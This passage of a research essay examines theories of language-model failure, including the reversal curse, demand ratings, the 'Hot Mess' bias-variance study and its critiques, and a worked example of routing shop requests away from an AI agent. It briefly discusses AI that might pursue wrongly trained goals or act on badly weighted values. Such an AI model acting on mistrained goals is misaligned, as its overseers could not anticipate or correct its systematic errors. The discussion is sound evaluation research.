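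The remedy is to decide which tasks fall outside a model's training data before testing them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reports experiments that do this by training models from scratch on data the researchers fully control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a similar plan to train a small model, one character at a time, on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then give it stories with misspelled words. The researchers can tell that the misspellings are new to the model without looking at its errors.

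This is much harder with commercial models. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that outsiders can't tell whether a test set is outside the training distribution, because companies don't release most of the training data. Even with the data, someone would still have to decide how different a task must be to count as outside. A cipher with a shift of two is very close to one with a shift of three if we compare the steps, but not if we compare how often people use them. McCoy and colleagues chose frequency as their measure and estimated it from a public collection of web text, so their version of the theory can turn out to be wrong.

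Users can't use the theory to predict whether a model will fail tomorrow until someone can identify which tasks fall outside the training data. That is a reason to reject it, even if the tasks can't be identified because companies keep their data secret. The theory could still be true, and a developer with access to the data might be able to test it.

### Stating which models the theory covers

A failure may come from one model, from a way of training models or from neural networks in general. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) discusses an argument by Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman that successes are therefore more informative than failures. A success shows that some neural network can do the task, while a failure might reflect only the current state of the technology. The paper replies that many tests can't distinguish a real success from a shortcut. This is a good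 reason to distrust some successes, but it doesn't make failures on the same tests easier to interpret.

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) gives social scientists practical advice on this problem. It distinguishes tasks that are beyond current language models, tasks that are beyond the particular model they chose, and tasks that model could do with a better prompt. It lists complex reasoning and logic among the things that models of the time struggled with, and recommends a different kind of tool for tasks beyond current models, at least until new AI tools appear. That qualification was wise, because Alpöge and Claude found their counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture the following year.

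A theory lasts longer if it covers all models with a certain feature rather than a list of named models. The explanation of the reversal curse based on training direction covers any model that has learned a fact only by predicting it in one direction. It therefore predicts which changes to training will help, and researchers can test that prediction on later models. McCoy and colleagues expected next-word training to still leave traces in a reasoning model, but their theory didn't predict how large those traces would be in o1.

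Careful limits can also make a theory useless. A claim that covers only GPT-4 with one prompt is hard to refute, but it is closer to an entry in a list of failures than to a theory. Adding an exception for every new model that succeeds would be monster-barring again. Narrowing a theory is reasonable when the new limit leads to further predictions, as it did when researchers found that reading text in both directions doesn't help a model that never has to produce the missing name.

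### Identifying a change that would remove the failure

Hempel's account of explanation has a well-known flaw. Anyone can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The philosopher James Woodward avoids this flaw by asking what would happen if someone intervened. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but using a lamp to lengthen the shadow wouldn't change the pole's height.

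A theory can predict a language model's errors without identifying their cause. Suppose a model's long answers contain more errors than its short ones. The theory that length causes the errors could predict them quite well, even if hard questions were causing both the length and the errors. In that case, making the model answer the same questions more briefly would leave the errors in place or add to them.

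A remedy can work without identifying the cause of a failure. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, MAKER's voting system let GPT-4.1-mini complete a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves, but that doesn't mean the lack of voting caused the model's mistakes. To identify the cause, a change has to act on the supposed cause and leave other things alone, as it did in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments on the reversal curse.

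Some causes are too expensive to change. Few people can retrain a leading model from scratch to see whether different training text would have prevented a failure. Woodward's account requires only that there be a fact about what would happen under the intervention, not that anyone carry it out. Astronomers can explain eclipses without moving the moon because they have very accurate laws to calculate from. AI researchers don't have such laws, so they usually need at least an experiment on a smaller model.

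### Separating a missing ability from other obstacles

Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget took this to mean that they don't understand that hidden objects still exist. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that many later researchers have argued that babies this young do understand this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements to reach it. The two explanations predict different results on a test that doesn't require reaching.

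A theory of AI failure that ignores such obstacles will make wrong predictions when someone removes them. For example, a theory that attributes every wrong answer about a picture to poor reasoning can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 solved most of the ACRE puzzles once it had better descriptions of the pictures.

However, whether a factor counts as part of an ability or as an obstacle to it depends on the test. Limited memory is an obstacle in a grammar test, but memory is the ability that a recall test measures. A customer may not care about the distinction, since a model that reasons well but misreads pictures will still give wrong answers about them. A theory therefore has to do more than describe what a model "really" understands. It has to specify the ability and the obstacles before the test, so that nobody can reclassify a factor to suit the result.

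### Using labels that other people can reproduce

Before researchers can explain why a model often overlooks conditions, they have to agree on which answers do. Otherwise their theory may explain the labellers' habits instead. Compositional Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve of Beesetty's models when the checks were applied in one order, but in only one model when they were applied in another. A theory of why language models are especially prone to Collapse would therefore have explained an effect of the order of the checks.

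Theorists can revise their labels later if they begin with something that others can recognise, such as whether the final answer was right. Agreement doesn't make a label correct: for centuries people agreed that whales were fish, until a better theory of animals changed the label. Someone could therefore argue that theories should come before labels, and that insisting on agreement favours superficial categories. But people could identify whales reliably throughout, which allowed zoologists to discover that whales breathe air and suckle their young.

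### Three levels of explanation

A theory can meet some of these requirements but not others because explanations work at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level).

| Level | Cash register | Language model |
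|---|---|---|
| Problem | Finding a total that doesn't depend on the order of the items | Predicting the next token |
| Procedure | Adding digits from right to left and carrying | For example, spelling out a word before counting its letters |
| Machinery | Gears or electronic circuits | Artificial neurons and the connections between them |

McCoy and colleagues analyze AI systems in terms of the problem they are trained to solve. This approach has an advantage because developers choose the training objective, so people know it exactly even when they don't understand the network. But in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that the objective doesn't determine what develops inside the model. Kelly compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river gravity acting on water. The description is true, but it doesn't explain why the river takes one course rather than another.

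Kelly doesn't think a catalogue of the machinery would be enough either. Researchers found that GPT-2 Small uses 26 components, in seven groups, for the small task of working out which person a sentence refers to. Thousands of such findings would be like a parts list for an engine, which doesn't explain how the engine works. Kelly therefore calls for a "middle-level theory" of the procedures, and proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which preserve the patterns in text but lose the links between statements and their evidence. This may help explain why a model can produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. To meet the requirement about new cases, the idea would also have to predict which references a model will invent.

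Researchers disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* places circuits, which are groups of components that do one job together, at the level of machinery. Kelly uses circuits as evidence about procedures and reserves the lowest level for the general design of the network and the computers that run it. The levels are best seen as a way of sorting questions rather than as parts of a model.

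An explanation at one level is enough for some purposes. McCoy and colleagues could predict that GPT-4 would do worse on rare ciphers without knowing how it decoded them. Predicting which models would overcome the difficulty requires knowing something about the procedure they use, since a model that moves each letter separately, or writes a program to do it, should be less affected by how common the message is. To repair a single wrong answer inside the network, researchers also have to find the machinery that produces it. The reversal curse is one of the few failures with some evidence at all three levels, and no single level would have explained why it is worse for longer names.

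### Mitchell's principles for the evidence

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles, drawn mostly from research on babies and animals, for measuring what AI can do. The principles also limit what can count as evidence for a theory of failure.

| Mitchell's principle | What it requires in a test of a failure theory |
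|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see machines as human | Don't assume that a step people find easy is easy for a model |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments | Test at least one rival explanation of the failure |
| Vary the test items | Check that the predicted failure appears in new versions |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Find out how the model reached its right answers as well as its wrong ones |
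| Distinguish performance from competence | Remove obstacles unrelated to the ability |
| Analyse errors and accept negative results | Publish the cases where the model was expected to fail and didn't |

Mitchell illustrates the need for control experiments with a dispute about babies. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others, and their control experiments ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

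In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When it bounced at the bottom instead, the babies' preference changed, and when it bounced in both places, they chose each puppet about equally often. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell doesn't consider the question settled, but she thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, partly because conferences dismiss repeated experiments as "incremental".

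The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* followed a similar course in a few months, so AI researchers can work this way. But they rarely publish the failures they expected and didn't find, which is how I applied the last principle in the table to failure theories. Without those results, a theory that got half of its predictions right could appear to have got them all right.

### Whether accurate prediction is enough

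People who only need a warning may not need an explanation. Saban's method uses the results of a similar model to predict which groups of questions a model will fail, without identifying any cause. The program that reads a robot controller's internal state can also be useful without a theory. On new tasks, the three kinds of failure it ranked as most likely still included the right one at well above the baseline rate. An operator could prepare for the most dangerous of the three by stopping the robot, letting it try again or handing control to a person.

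If we can predict failures but not explain them, we don't know when the predictions will stop working. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but it also falls when someone carries it up a mountain, where the pressure is lower in any weather. A person who knows why the barometer works can allow for the height. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since predictions from word summaries lost more accuracy on new tasks than predictions from demand ratings did. This suggests that the ratings depend less on the particular questions, though it doesn't prove that they identify causes.

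A predictor can also work well for one question and badly for a very similar one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts. Across 440 combinations of model and concept, more consistent models made more mistakes, after allowing for benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would be. The result might therefore help someone choose between models, but not decide which of a model's answers to check. It also doesn't show that making a model less consistent would prevent any mistakes.

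Accurate prediction is therefore enough for someone using a system on the kinds of task the predictor has already handled. A developer who wants to repair the system needs more, as does anyone who wants to know what will happen after the model or the task changes.

### Dividing errors into systematic and inconsistent parts

All seven requirements assume that failures follow some pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested how far this is true by asking models the same questions many times. A model's error is systematic if it makes the same mistake every time, and at least partly inconsistent if its answers vary between attempts.

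The study uses a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model's results never differ from their average.

In their coding experiment, each program either passes or fails a test. If it passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models.

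| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tests and never passes the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes every test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes every test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two models have the same average score, but only the first model's failures are predictable test by test. The third has the highest error-incoherence although it fails least often. For a single test, this measure is the pass rate. It adds information only when it combines many tests, by showing whether the model fails the same ones each time.

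Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, safety questions and 500 software repairs. They collected at least 30 answers to almost every question. Across these tasks, the share of errors that came from inconsistency grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistency for every model except Sonnet 4.

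The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

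### What critics made of the study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry that developers could train the wrong goals into a model by mistake, and that these goals would produce systematic errors.

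RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" in this sense has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that hardly ever failed would count as highly incoherent if its variance were tiny and its bias even tinier. RobertM also points out that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions in one test, and argues that results from such models don't justify conclusions about superintelligent AI.

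One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post accompanying the paper and revised it. The researcher maintained that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was extremely robust, and that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent. RobertM's objection to the name is convincing, since a reproducible measurement can still mislead people if its label suggests something else, but the objection does not undermine the finding about task length.

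*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the interpretation of that finding. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The longer half of the answers would then vary more because of the question, not because long reasoning makes models erratic. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers didn't control the length of the reasoning. In the one experiment that did change it, by giving models larger reasoning budgets, the answers mostly varied less.

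The measure doesn't identify a cause either. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more. Failures that remain after both changes would be failures of values. Nobody had run these tests when the post appeared. The first might mislead, because repeating information also signals that it is important, and an agent with badly weighted values might respond to that signal.

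In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) warns regulators against concluding that they should concentrate on accidents. A model's answers can stay consistent with one another while they all drift from the truth, for instance after an update. Kinne, who founded a venture built on a method for detecting such drift, argues that the study by Hägele and colleagues can't reveal it. With a list of right answers, the study's method would count the drift as bias. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a list, and in much real work nobody has one.

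### Rates and single cases

Evidence from mortgage applications seems to contradict the view that models fail erratically. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on each question twice, with a different set of documents each time. When Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. *MortarBench* attributes the vast majority of errors to false beliefs rather than chance.

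The ratios don't establish that, because random errors can produce them too. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing each of 90 easy questions and a 50% chance of failing each of ten hard ones, and every attempt is independent. A failure on the first version means the question is probably hard, so the chance of a second failure is about 43%, compared with about 4% after a success. The ratio is almost 12, although the model has no false beliefs and its failures on the hard questions are random. The *MortarBench* figures do show that failures are concentrated on certain questions, a regularity that a theory could explain.

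Physicists have an excellent theory of radioactive decay. It predicts how many atoms in a large sample will decay in an hour, but not when a particular atom will decay. A theory of inconsistent errors can work the same way. If it predicts that a model will answer a certain question correctly 70% of the time, a tester can run the question 1,000 times and expect between about 670 and 730 successes. A result of 500 would count heavily against the theory.

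For a single attempt at that question, the best prediction is that the model will succeed, and this will be wrong three times in ten. Someone who knows only the question and the model can't do better, however good the theory is. If the errors are systematic, that person could in principle predict every one.

Bias and variance also respond to different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging isn't possible once an agent has sent money or deleted a file.

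Whether an error is random can depend on what the observer knows. Two attempts at the same question look identical to someone who sees only the question, but the model's internal state may differ between them before it answers. A program that reads that state might predict a failure that nobody could predict from the question alone, provided that it also works on tasks it hasn't seen.

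## Lists, taxonomies and theories compared as guides to decisions

People who use AI have to decide which tasks to give it, even when no one can explain its failures. The table compares lists, taxonomies and the main theories on six of the seven requirements for a good theory, grouped in pairs. The seventh, that other people can reproduce the labels, mainly affects taxonomies, because most of the theories predict whether answers will be right or wrong, and people usually agree on which are which.

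| Method | Predicts new cases, including successes? | States its conditions and models beforehand? | Separates the cause from other obstacles and tests it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of failures | No: it covers only past failures | No: it usually just names the model | No: it describes outputs |
| Taxonomy with rates | Partly: it gives a rate for similar cases | Partly: it covers the system and cases sampled | Rarely: only if someone tries a remedy |
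| Likely text is easier (McCoy and colleagues) | Yes: which of two tasks is harder | Mostly: web text gives frequencies, but the size of the effect varies | Partly: matched tasks, no retraining |
| Once-seen facts (Kalai and colleagues) | Partly: an overall error rate | Partly: it needs the training text of a base model | Partly: simulations changed the training data |
| Demand ratings (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes: question by question, less well on new benchmarks | Yes: the ratings come before the answers | No: nobody changed one demand alone |
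| Errors adding up over steps (Sinha and colleagues, Ord) | Partly: success by length, if steps are alike | Partly: each model needs its own error rate | Partly: adding past errors lowered accuracy |
| Training direction (the reversal curse) | Yes: which facts a model can't reverse | Yes, if the training text is known | Yes: hiding the name in training restored recall, never hiding it didn't |

The explanation of the reversal curse does best, but it covers only one narrow failure. Demand ratings cover far more tasks, but with much weaker evidence about causes. A company choosing between these methods also has to consider what the information costs and how soon it goes out of date.

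### Which customer requests to withhold

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 customer requests a month and wants an AI agent to handle as many as possible. A request costs $4 if a person handles it, and a mistake by the agent costs $40 on average. For simplicity, suppose also that people make no mistakes and the agent costs nothing to run. The shop should give a request to a person whenever the agent's chance of failing is above 10%.

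The shop starts with a list of 40 known failures. In one, the agent cancelled the wrong order for a customer who had two similar ones. The shop could withhold requests from the agent whenever a customer has two open orders, but it can't tell from the list whether the agent fails on one such request in five or one in five thousand. If the agent fails on fewer than 10% of them, withholding them wastes money.

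To get rates, the shop draws 1,000 requests at random, lets the agent handle them and has staff check every result.

| Kind of request | Requests a month | Failures in the sample | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 6,000 | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 30 |
| Simple refund | 2,500 | 5 of 250 (2%) | 50 |
| Several changes to an order | 1,000 | 12 of 100 (12%) | 120 |
| Warranty dispute | 500 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 100 |

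If the agent handled everything, its 300 mistakes would cost $12,000 a month. Having people handle the last two kinds of request would cost $6,000, and the 80 remaining mistakes would cost $3,200, so the shop would save $2,800 a month. If checking a request costs as much as handling one, the sample costs $4,000 and pays for itself in less than two months. But the rates for small groups are rough. Twelve failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 20%, so the shop can't be sure that keeping these orders from the agent saves money.

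This table sorts requests rather than failures. The shop has to decide which requests to withhold from the agent before it acts, and a failure such as "missed one of the changes" can be seen only afterwards. A taxonomy of failures helps with this decision only if someone has also recorded which kinds of request led to the failures.

With a theory, the shop can divide the requests more finely. Suppose the agent makes each change to an order correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. It will then fail on 8.7% of orders with three changes and 11.5% of orders with four. The shop should withhold from the agent only orders with four or more changes. It can test the theory by comparing the predicted failure rates for two, three and five changes with its own records.

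The theory also has to be based on the right quantity. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) re-examined five papers often cited as evidence that reliability falls steeply as texts get longer. In each paper, the fall tracked something other than the number of tokens, such as the number of facts a model had to combine. A long message that asks for one change may therefore be safer than a short one that asks for five.

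### What to check, and what to do about a new model

The list gives the shop 40 ready-made tests. Failure modes are more useful for designing routine checks. For example, if many failures are missed changes, staff can compare the changes requested with those in the order record.

The timing of a check can matter as much as its content. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system that helps economists turn a puzzle in their data into a theory. It lists five failure modes, each tied to a stage of the work and needing its own check. Two of them leave no trace in the finished paper, so someone has to look for them while the work is under way. These are choosing the wrong family of models and assuming, without saying so, that a quantity in a derivation is positive or negative. Similarly, the shop can't tell from the message "Your refund is on its way" whether the agent confirmed who the customer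 was.

Complaints are a poor guide to failures that customers don't notice. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, built a taxonomy of these silent failures by following one personal-assistant agent in continuous use. A theory can suggest checks before a failure occurs. For example, McCoy and colleagues' work gives the shop a reason to test product codes that look like common words.

Suppose the shop replaces the model. It can rerun the 40 old failures, but a perfect score would show only that the new model gets those cases right. The categories in its taxonomy will probably still be useful, but the old rates may not be. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) sorted three models' failures on spatial problems into categories that included "Evasion", declining the task or returning an empty answer, and "Local-Only", getting the parts right but not making them fit together. Giving the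 models tools cut Evasion from 68% to 44% of GPT-5.2's failures. For Claude Sonnet, it cut Local-Only from 68% to 44% and tripled Evasion, while Gemini's failures hardly changed. A company that had studied only one of these models would have predicted the others' failures badly.

The rule that more changes mean more risk will probably still hold when the shop replaces the model, but the 97% figure may not. If the shop tests the new model on 300 single changes and it again gets 97% right, the true figure could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. At 95%, the agent should handle orders with at most two changes, and at 99%, orders with up to ten. The shop can use the theory to decide what to measure, but it still needs to run a lot of tests.

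A theory's value also depends on how often the shop replaces its model. If the shop changed models every month and needed a new $4,000 sample each time, savings of $2,800 would never cover the cost. A theory that carried over to each new model and needed only a small sample would then be worth much more than it is to a shop that keeps the same model for a year.

### The case for a local catalogue

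Many companies could reasonably use a taxonomy without going on to a theory. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the kinds of failure are endless across all possible uses of AI, but few and repetitive within a bounded use such as customer support or contract review. On this view, a company needs a catalogue of the failure modes in its own use and a fix for each common one.

Some fixes work without any theory of why the model fails. If a program blocks every token that would break a required format, the model can't produce a badly formatted answer, whatever caused its earlier formatting errors. Arbuzov and colleagues cite another case, in which letting a model write programs to solve school mathematics problems eliminated calculation errors, which had made up 30% of its failures. The remaining failures were mostly faulty reasoning or misunderstood questions, which need other fixes.

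The argument rests on two propositions. The first is that no finite set of fixes can cover an endless series of failures if every finite set that covers the earlier failures misses the next one. This is nearly true by definition, as the paper acknowledges. It is also a claim about the worst case, since the uncovered kinds of failure could be endless in number and still account for very few failures.

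The second proposition estimates how many fixes a bounded use needs. Let *C* be the number of failure modes, *e* the error rate at the decisions where the model is likely to go wrong, and *ε* the error rate the company wants. If each fix removes one failure mode, starting with the most common, a sufficient number of fixes is

*C*^(1 − *ε*/*e*), rounded up

If there are 17 failure modes, fixing the five most common is enough to halve the error rate, fixing 13 cuts it to a tenth, and fixing all 17 is needed to cut it to a hundredth. These figures assume that the *m* most common of *C* modes cause a share ln *m* / ln *C* of the errors, so the top five of 17 cause about 57%. Arbuzov and colleagues call this formula a planning approximation and haven't measured it in any single use. The error rate is per decision, so a task with many difficult decisions needs a much lower rate, which can mean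 fixing almost every failure mode.

### From "few so far" to "few"

A catalogue of failures may be short because its categories are broad. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two types of error, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86% of 14 models' failures on a set of programming problems. In such tests, an AssertionError usually means only that the program returned the wrong result, so the label can cover many different mistakes.

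A taxonomy can group errors that need different fixes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a program to describe individual errors and merge the descriptions into broader categories. In its example, "unit conversion error" and "incorrect formula" both become "calculation errors", although a unit converter would fix only the first. The resulting 17 categories cover errors from 83 models, but a company may need more than 17 fixes.

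Even if the labels are good, one count can't show how fast a catalogue will grow. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known modes rises at most with the logarithm of the number of failures seen. If 10,000 failures gave 17 modes, a million would then give about 26. They also consider growth as a power of the number of failures, and one such curve gives the same 17 modes at 10,000 failures but about 70 at a million. Telling the two apart would require recording how the count grows as failures accumulate. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published such a record for language models.

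The shop can use Turing's method to estimate roughly what share of future failures will be of kinds it hasn't seen. If three of the 30 failures in its sample are each the only one of its kind, that share is about 10%, or about 30 of next month's 300 failures. If those 30 are clumsy apologies, they would do little harm, but one message that sent a customer's address to a stranger might do more harm than all the others.

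Arbuzov and colleagues also haven't tested their framework on the work of agents, although they name customer-support agents as a bounded use. Their definition of a bounded use fixes the requests, users, data, rules and time period, among other things, but not the model, so a new model could bring new failure modes within the same bounded use. The evidence supports starting with a local catalogue, but not closing it to new entries.

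### How reliability engineers use both

Engineers have combined tables of failures with theories of failure for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the late 1950s, they list how each part can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Many also rank the failures by likelihood and severity. A designer who knows that an electrically operated switch may fail to close can add a backup without knowing why such switches fail.

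A relay may fail to close because its contacts have corroded or because repeated use has weakened its spring. An engineer with a physical model of metal fatigue can estimate how long a new spring will last under a heavier load, before anyone has recorded a failure.

The US military's reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, shows what can go wrong when people use a table where they need a model. According to Electronics Cooling, an early edition gave every single-chip integrated circuit the same failure rate, 0.4 per million hours, regardless of environment. At that rate, 10,000 chips running for a year would have about 35 failures, which is useful to know when ordering spares. But the rate was the same for a chip in a cool office and one beside a jet engine. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) says the handbook's method later assumed a generic constant rate for each type of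 component.

Their critique is an appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). The report describes how commercial industries make designs reliable by using design methods that build in reliability from the start and by testing prototypes to find and fix failure modes. For military systems, it recommends modern design methods, especially those based on the physics of failure, over the handbook.

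The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody has a theory of language models as good as the theory of metal fatigue. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence in a system. Engineers normally also need to understand thoroughly how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. To establish by testing that the agent makes a certain mistake less than once in a million requests, for example, the shop would need about three million requests without that mistake. At 10,000 requests a month, that would take 25 years.

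Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend surrounding AI with simpler systems that guard against its errors. For example, an ordinary program could block any refund larger than the customer's payment. This guard works whatever caused the error and whichever model the shop uses, which may be the best reason to think a company can often do without a theory. But a guard needs a clear rule, and no simple rule would catch bad advice about a warranty, so the shop still needs to know when the agent is likely to give such advice.

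### What it costs not to know where a system fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) calculates how much that knowledge is worth. He imagines tasks arranged along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap.

Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. If the walker can't see the supports and considers an average above 6 metres unsafe, the sensible choice is not to cross. A user who can see where an AI's knowledge is dense can use the AI there and avoid the gaps.

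A company may still meet fewer difficult tasks than a benchmark contains. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a revised version of the paper, Gans (2026) states more carefully that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. A benchmark with equal numbers of the shop's four kinds of request would give a failure rate of 8.6%, compared with the shop's own rate of 3%. For a repair company with 50% warranty disputes, 30% orders with several changes and 10% each of the other two kinds, the rate would be about 14%. Gans therefore wants AI providers to report results by category, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of tasks.

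The original model also puts a value on knowing where the AI fails. A perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without AI is worth 0. The important quantity is the user's tolerance for error divided by the AI's average error. Gans's formulas give these average values per task:

| Tolerance ÷ average error | Using AI for every task | Using AI only where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
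| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the first row, someone who can't tell which tasks the AI does well and which it does badly would refuse to use it and lose the 0.18 it could have provided. The same person would lose 0.34 in the second row, about a third of the value of a perfect answer, and only 0.05 in the third. Knowing where a system fails is therefore most valuable when the system is almost good enough to use for everything. Checking each task for likely error is worthwhile in the second row if a check takes less than 0.34 worth of effort, but rarely in the third.

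Users can learn where the AI fails by trying it, but this may be slow. Gans analyses a user who always tests the kind of task they know least about. For one kind of very uneven reliability, his formula implies that halving the remaining uncertainty takes roughly four times as many tests if reliability depends on one feature of the task, and roughly 64 times as many if it depends on five. Gans calls the result a "speed limit", but it is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so fewer tests might be enough. A good theory would help by reducing the number of features to explore. If the shop knew that only the number of changes mattered, it could ignore the customer's wording, the product and the time of day.

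Users can also stop learning too early. If the shop withholds all warranty disputes, it gets no evidence when a new model becomes good at them. Gans shows that users gain nothing from an improvement on tasks they don't try, and can't infer from the tasks they do try, until they explore further. The shop could avoid this by having the agent draft answers to 50 withheld disputes a month and having staff check the drafts before sending anything.

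Gans assumes that an upgrade never makes the AI worse at any task, which developers can't guarantee. If an upgrade can make the AI worse, the shop also has to keep checking the tasks it trusts the AI with. Even an upgrade that makes nothing worse can help much more with some tasks than with others. For example, Morris and colleagues compared two tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro improved mainly on the visual puzzles.

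### From a complaint to a theory and back

The shop can combine these methods. Suppose a customer complains that she asked the agent to cancel three items and it cancelled only two. Staff search the records and find a dozen similar cases, which gives them a failure mode. The cases suggest that too many changes in one request cause the failure. To test this, the shop splits a random half of the requests with several changes into single changes and leaves the rest as they are. If the agent fails much less often on the split requests, the shop has good evidence for the cause. It can then look for other requests likely to fail before anyone complains, such as a school's request to change the sizes of 30 shirts.

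Cemri and colleagues have automated part of this cycle. When their program for redesigning groups of agents stops making progress, it compares the current taxonomy with recent records and adds, merges or renames failure codes. The revised codes guide the next redesign, which produces new records.

Economists have also used a program to search for choices that contradict expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). The program found well-known exceptions, such as the Allais paradox, and others that nobody had documented. The shop could search its records in the same way for orders that the agent got wrong even though they had only one change. Under the shop's theory such failures are unlikely, so a cluster of them would suggest a cause that the theory leaves out.
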